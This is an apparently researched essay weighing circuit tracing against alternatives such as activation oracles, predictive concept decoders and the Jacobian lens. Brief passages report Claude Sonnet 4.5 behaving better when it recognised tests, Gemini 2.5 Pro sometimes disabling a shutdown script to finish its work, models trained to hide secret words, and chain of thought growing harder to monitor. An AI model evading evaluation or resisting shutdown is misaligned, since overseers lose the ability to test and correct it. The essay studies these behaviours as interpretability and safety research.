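*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many methods for explaining neural networks find plausible explanations even in networks with random parameters. In its demonstration, a randomized version of the language model BERT processed 300 sentences from film reviews. A probe trained on the model's internal activity could tell positive from negative reviews better than chance, though the model had learned nothing about sentiment.

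Correcting for multiple tests would fix only the simplest cases. According to the paper, the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence. Large networks often have more than one mechanism that can produce an answer on its own. In the Dallas graph, the route through Texas and the direct shortcut might each be enough. A researcher who tests only one could find good support for it and never notice the other.

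The paper makes this precise by treating an explanation e as a simplified model that must answer questions about the real one, such as what the output would be without the Texas features. Its error is

L(e) = average over questions q of D(true answer to q, answer that e gives to q)

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. The evidence singles out one explanation only if no other has an equally low error. If several do, researchers should report all of them, or ask more varied questions until only one is left. Choosing the simplest doesn't always help, because studies of small networks have found many different circuits that are equally small and equally accurate.

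The paper also recommends reporting uncertainty and comparing every finding with what the same method finds in a network that lacks the mechanism. Twenty randomised networks can be enough, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

Comparison with a randomised model would take more compute for circuit tracing than for most methods. A transcoder trained on the real model would fail on a randomised one, and the graph would consist mostly of error nodes, so a fair comparison would require training new transcoders for each randomised model. Scrambling the graph takes much less compute, but it tests only the automatic reader, not the graph.

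### Graphs as a source of hypotheses

One reply is that this sets the wrong standard. Patel and colleagues describe circuit tracing as a tool for generating hypotheses. They point out that graphs gave the first evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes, and that later studies set out to characterise such planning properly. A hypothesis can turn out to be false without discrediting the method that produced it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this and explicitly exempts exploratory work from its requirements.

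The two positions are therefore compatible as long as someone tests the hypotheses. A researcher who studies one graph for two hours can realistically do that, but when software explains a thousand graphs overnight, most of its explanations will never be tested, and people may come to treat them as findings.

An automatic reader should do better than chance even if we use it only to suggest hypotheses. If its explanations of scrambled graphs are as interesting as its explanations of real ones, a researcher who follows up its suggestions might as well pick graphs at random. We can measure this by testing its hypotheses and comparing how many pass when they come from real graphs and when they come from scrambled ones.

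### What a trustworthy reader would have to pass

These studies suggest six tests for software that reads graphs without a person:

1. Its main groups and paths stay the same under different pruning thresholds and with a second transcoder, and it reports those that don't.
2. It explains networks built from known programs, as well as mechanisms in ordinary models that nobody had published when its own training data ended.
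3. Its labels predict activations on new texts, with wrong answers taken from closely related groups.
4. It states in advance which new answer steering will produce. Its groups then produce that answer more often than random features with the same number, layers and influence, given equally many attempts.
5. It finds no explanation when someone shuffles the feature descriptions or rewires the edges. If it still reports a route from Dallas through Texas to Austin, it has taken the story from the prompt.
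6. Repeated runs on the same graph give compatible explanations, and its report includes the experiments that failed.

The shuffled graph is probably the best check to run first, since it needs no experts, steering or new transcoders. It would also help show whether the pipeline of Patel and colleagues derived its intermediate states and countries from the features or from the prompt alone.

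## Is circuit tracing still worth scaling?

Running the existing tools on more prompts takes modest resources, and few people would object to it. The dispute is about whether to train transcoders for much larger models and spend years improving the method. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did much to develop circuit tracing, but both have since moved their interpretability teams towards other work. Several methods that take fewer resources can answer some of the same questions.

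### The case for scaling

Attribution graphs can reveal mechanisms that nobody thought to test for. A researcher using a probe must first choose a concept to look for, such as honesty, whereas a graph shows whichever features influenced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues, in their joint post of August 2025, compare this to the cataloguing of finch beaks that inspired the theory of evolution.

Anthropic's study of 129 multiple-choice questions shows how finding a mechanism can help explain a model's behaviour. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered every question correctly, but when the user first announced a harmful purpose, its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. The answers alone don't show whether Haiku had failed to recall the facts or was withholding them. The researchers found that harm-detection features interacted with a refusal feature, and that this interaction turned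 attention heads away from the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 per cent.

There is also a long-term argument for fully understanding neural networks, which Leo Gao makes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao works at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion. He compares behavioural tests to looking for a software bug by printing one value at a time, and understanding the network to using a debugger, which exposes many wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI systems to be very different from current models. A safety technique is more likely to keep working on them, or at least to give some warning before it fails, if people know why it works.

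This is an argument for understanding models better, though not necessarily for training more transcoders. Gao describes circuit tracing as giving up some rigour to scale to frontier models. Gao's team trains small models with very few connections, whose circuits a person can often fully understand in a day. Even so, every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests the team can think of.

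Supporters of scaling can also point out that the tools are free and that software can label a graph for 5 to 60 cents. But this strengthens the case for scaling only if people spend less time on each discovery, and there is little evidence that they do. In the search of 1,000 Wikipedia graphs, Patel and colleagues reviewed ten and found two interesting. At two hours per graph, that would be ten hours of reading for each find, compared with eight hours at Anthropic's success rate of one in four. The comparison is rough, because they may have read faster and were looking for surprises in ordinary text, but it doesn't show that the tools save time. Better software for reading graphs could change this, and one commenter on Gao's post thinks researchers may be able to automate much of the work.

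### Why Google DeepMind changed course

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. The team says it now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress on "proxy tasks", which are tests with an objective result, such as extracting a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model.

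The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It measured progress by how accurately a small number of features could reproduce a model's activity, but learned little from better scores about what the features were good for. Practical tests were more informative and often disappointing. For example, the team had predicted that classifiers built on features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

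The team thinks these lessons probably apply to transcoders too. That seems plausible, because transcoder developers also aim mainly for lower reconstruction error, and lower error doesn't guarantee that a reader can explain more prompts.

Two investigations of real models illustrate the team's preference for simple methods. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero because the model had become better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team there suppressed this recognition using the difference between the model's internal states on one pair of contrasting prompts. Misaligned behaviour then appeared in about 8 per cent of cases. Sparse autoencoder features did not work better, despite years of research on them.

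In the other investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Examining the internals of such a large model took a lot of resources, so the DeepMind researchers first read its chain of thought. Gemini seemed confused about which instruction took priority. Once the researchers made clear in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied.

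These cases are good evidence for trying simple methods first. They are weaker evidence about how useful a graph would have been, since the researchers stopped investigating Gemini as soon as the simple method worked. Despite its change of course, Google DeepMind still recommends graphs as "a standard tool" for anyone who has suitable transcoders and can make graphs without much trouble, and it credits cross-layer transcoders with the discovery of planning inside models. Less than three weeks later, it released the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders.

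In the comments on the post, Richard Ngo objects that focusing on measurable impact steers people away from important science. Ngo argues that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. The DeepMind researchers partly agree and want some of the field to keep doing curiosity-driven work, but they think such work is already over-represented because many researchers enjoy it most. Dan Hendrycks, a long-standing sceptic of mechanistic interpretability, thinks the field should have expected this outcome.

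### What Anthropic's team now works on

Lindsey wrote on 3 December 2026 that the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team had "shifted substantially" over the past year. The team had focused on breaking models down into interpretable components and describing how these work together, an agenda that includes circuit tracing. It now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team is also studying how models think at other levels of abstraction.

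One reason for the change is that a model's written reasoning may be getting less reliable as a guide to what it is doing. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

This weakens the case for relying on the method that worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, since a model's chain of thought can't reveal confusion that the model doesn't express there. It strengthens the case for looking inside models, but not necessarily with graphs. A monitor has to check many conversations as they happen, and reading a graph is far too slow for that. Investigating a single incident allows more time. Lindsey writes that such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" or on which parts of the context drove its decision.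 Graphs are better suited to the second question.

### Training a model to answer questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's internal activity as input and answers questions about it in plain language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by giving a copy of the model being studied some extra training. The question to the oracle contains placeholder tokens, and the software adds a recorded activation to the oracle's own state at each of them:

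new state = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's state at the placeholder, v is the recorded activation, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The formula scales v to the same length as h, so the oracle can take activations from any layer without separate adjustment.

The training set has about a million examples. In some, the oracle answers questions about the instructions a model was given or about properties of a text, such as whether a review is positive. In others, it predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the recorded activations.

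Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracle on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty of these were taboo models, each with its own secret word. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On a task with hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59 per cent and the best such method 52 per cent. Another method, which needs no access to the internals, has the model complete a user message that begins with words like "The secret is". It did better than the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tasks.

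Oracles take little compute to train. Training one took 10 hours on an H100 processor for an 8-billion-parameter model, and 90 hours on a newer H200 for Llama 3.3 70B. Draye and colleagues needed 136 processor-hours to train a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B, even though Llama 3.3 70B is more than 50 times larger.

However, a user can't see how the oracle reached its answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and then answer from that text. If someone asked an oracle whether a model's activations represented Texas, it could recover "the capital of the state containing Dallas" and infer Texas itself. Tests with taboo models are less vulnerable to this because the secret word isn't in the text. The paper proposes better training conversations, activations from several layers at once and a stronger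 injection, but predicts that a better unsupervised training task would bring the largest gains.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's activations directly into text, have a similar weakness. According to *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post criticising DeepMind's approach, such a system can invent the thoughts it is supposed to reveal, and nobody can trace which part of an activation led to the description.

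### Answering through a short list of concepts

A predictive concept decoder is easier to check. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) splits the task between an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the activity in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and selects 16 of 32,768 learned concepts for each token. The decoder is a language model that receives only these concepts and the user's question. Since the encoder never receives the question, it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer.

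They train both parts together on web text. The model reads a passage, and the decoder uses only the concepts to predict how the passage continues. Further training teaches the decoder to answer questions. On questions about what the model assumes about a user, the decoder eventually matched a version that could read all the activity, but restricting it to a few concepts reduced its accuracy on some more complex tasks.

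In one example, the model refused a harmful request and said it was concerned about the user's safety. The decoder instead cited legal liability, and someone using the decoder could see that concepts related to liability were active. This makes the decoder's answer more credible than an oracle's, but doesn't show that liability caused the refusal. Testing that would require changing those concepts and seeing whether the model still refused.

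The concepts also need labels, which can be misleading. When the model assumed that a user was male, the relevant concepts included some labelled "Jeff" and "Luis". These may well respond to men more generally, but a reader couldn't tell from the labels.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens shows which concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Anthropic introduced the lens in a 2026 study of what it calls Claude's "global workspace", which holds thoughts that don't appear in the output.

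The circuit-tracer library computes its edges with a Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a change at one point in the model affects a later point. This Jacobian holds for only one prompt. The lens averages Jacobians over many token positions to produce one fixed matrix for each layer. This matrix translates the model's state at that layer into tokens, and anyone can reuse it on new prompts without training a transcoder.

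Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens, in October 2026. Some positions give very noisy Jacobians that distort the average, so the J++ lens groups similar activations, computes a matrix for each group and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, this mostly discards the groups that give poor results. In Anthropic's tests, the J++ lens revealed the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning more reliably than the original did. Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration for Qwen3.6-27B.

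On the Dallas prompt, a good lens should show "Texas" in the middle layers. But it wouldn't show whether "Texas" came from "Dallas", or whether the model used it to reach "Austin". The lens also describes every concept in single tokens, which may work badly for a concept like "adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9".

| Method | What a user gets | Models studied | Main thing it gives up |
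|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph | Features and their effects on one another | Claude 3.5 Haiku; open models with transcoders, up to 27B | Speed, and any computation hidden in errors or attention |
| Activation oracle | An answer in plain language | Claude 3.5 Haiku; open models up to 70B | A way to trace where the answer came from |
| Predictive concept decoder | An answer and the concepts behind it | Llama 3.1 8B | How the concepts arose, and some accuracy |
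| Jacobian lens | Tokens for the concepts at each layer | Claude; Qwen3.6-27B | Connections between concepts |

### Does the question need a chain of causes?

Published tests of these alternatives don't settle which method is best. Karvonen and colleagues compared their oracle with earlier lenses, sparse autoencoders and steering, among other methods. Huang and colleagues used direct prompting, sparse autoencoders and a question-answering model without a concept list as baselines. Neither study lists attribution graphs among its baselines. The Circuit Oracle agents use graphs and also worked on taboo models, but they were compared with specialised methods that use no graph.

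A readout is enough for taboo models, because the user wants to know the secret word and doesn't need to know how the model keeps it secret. The same is true of a monitor that only has to raise an alarm when a model seems to be planning something harmful.

In the multiple-choice study, by contrast, a readout might have shown whether Haiku still represented the right answer when the user announced a harmful purpose, but not how harm detection and refusal together kept the model from using it. That explanation was useful because it identified a single feature whose suppression largely fixed the problem. However, the important step was in attention, which ordinary attribution graphs leave out, so the example favours extending the method over simply training larger transcoders.

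### Do the results hold on frontier-size models?

Google DeepMind writes that most interpretability techniques struggle with today's important behaviours, which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of thought. The problem is acute for circuit tracing because each graph explains one step of one output. By contrast, an oracle can take in the activations of a whole prompt at once.

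Supporters can reply that the method shouldn't be judged on small models. Lindsey and colleagues found that the mechanisms in small open models were often less "exciting" than those in Haiku, and the study of planning in Qwen-3 found the clearest mechanism in the largest model. If interesting mechanisms mostly appear in larger models, the free tools may look less useful than they would with better transcoders for those models. But larger models also take more compute to trace and probably have more complicated mechanisms, so the share of useful graphs could rise or fall.

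Tracing neurons would avoid the cost of transcoders. Cammarata reports that most neurons are understandable even in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* describes talks between OpenAI and Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and Altman's particular interest in Cammarata's research. If Cammarata's findings hold up, they would favour scaling circuit tracing but weaken the case for spending more on transcoders.

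### What can outsiders do with closed models?

Outsiders can't trace Claude or GPT models, because the developers keep the parameters private. This seriously limits the argument that circuit tracing is worth scaling because the tools are free. A researcher can make thousands of graphs for Gemma at almost no cost and still learn nothing certain about the models most people use.

Oracles, concept decoders and lenses take fewer resources than circuit tracing, but they don't solve this problem because they all need the model's activations, which a company's public service normally doesn't provide. The realistic alternatives for outsiders are methods that need only the model's text, such as changing the prompt or reading the chain of thought where the company shows it.

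The choice is different within a company, where researchers have the parameters and can train transcoders once, then use them for every later investigation of the same model. But companies replace their models often, and each new model may need new transcoders. Further training has adapted existing transcoders to a new version of the same model, as with Gemma Scope 2. For an entirely new model, an oracle or a lens is likely to be ready much sooner than new transcoders.
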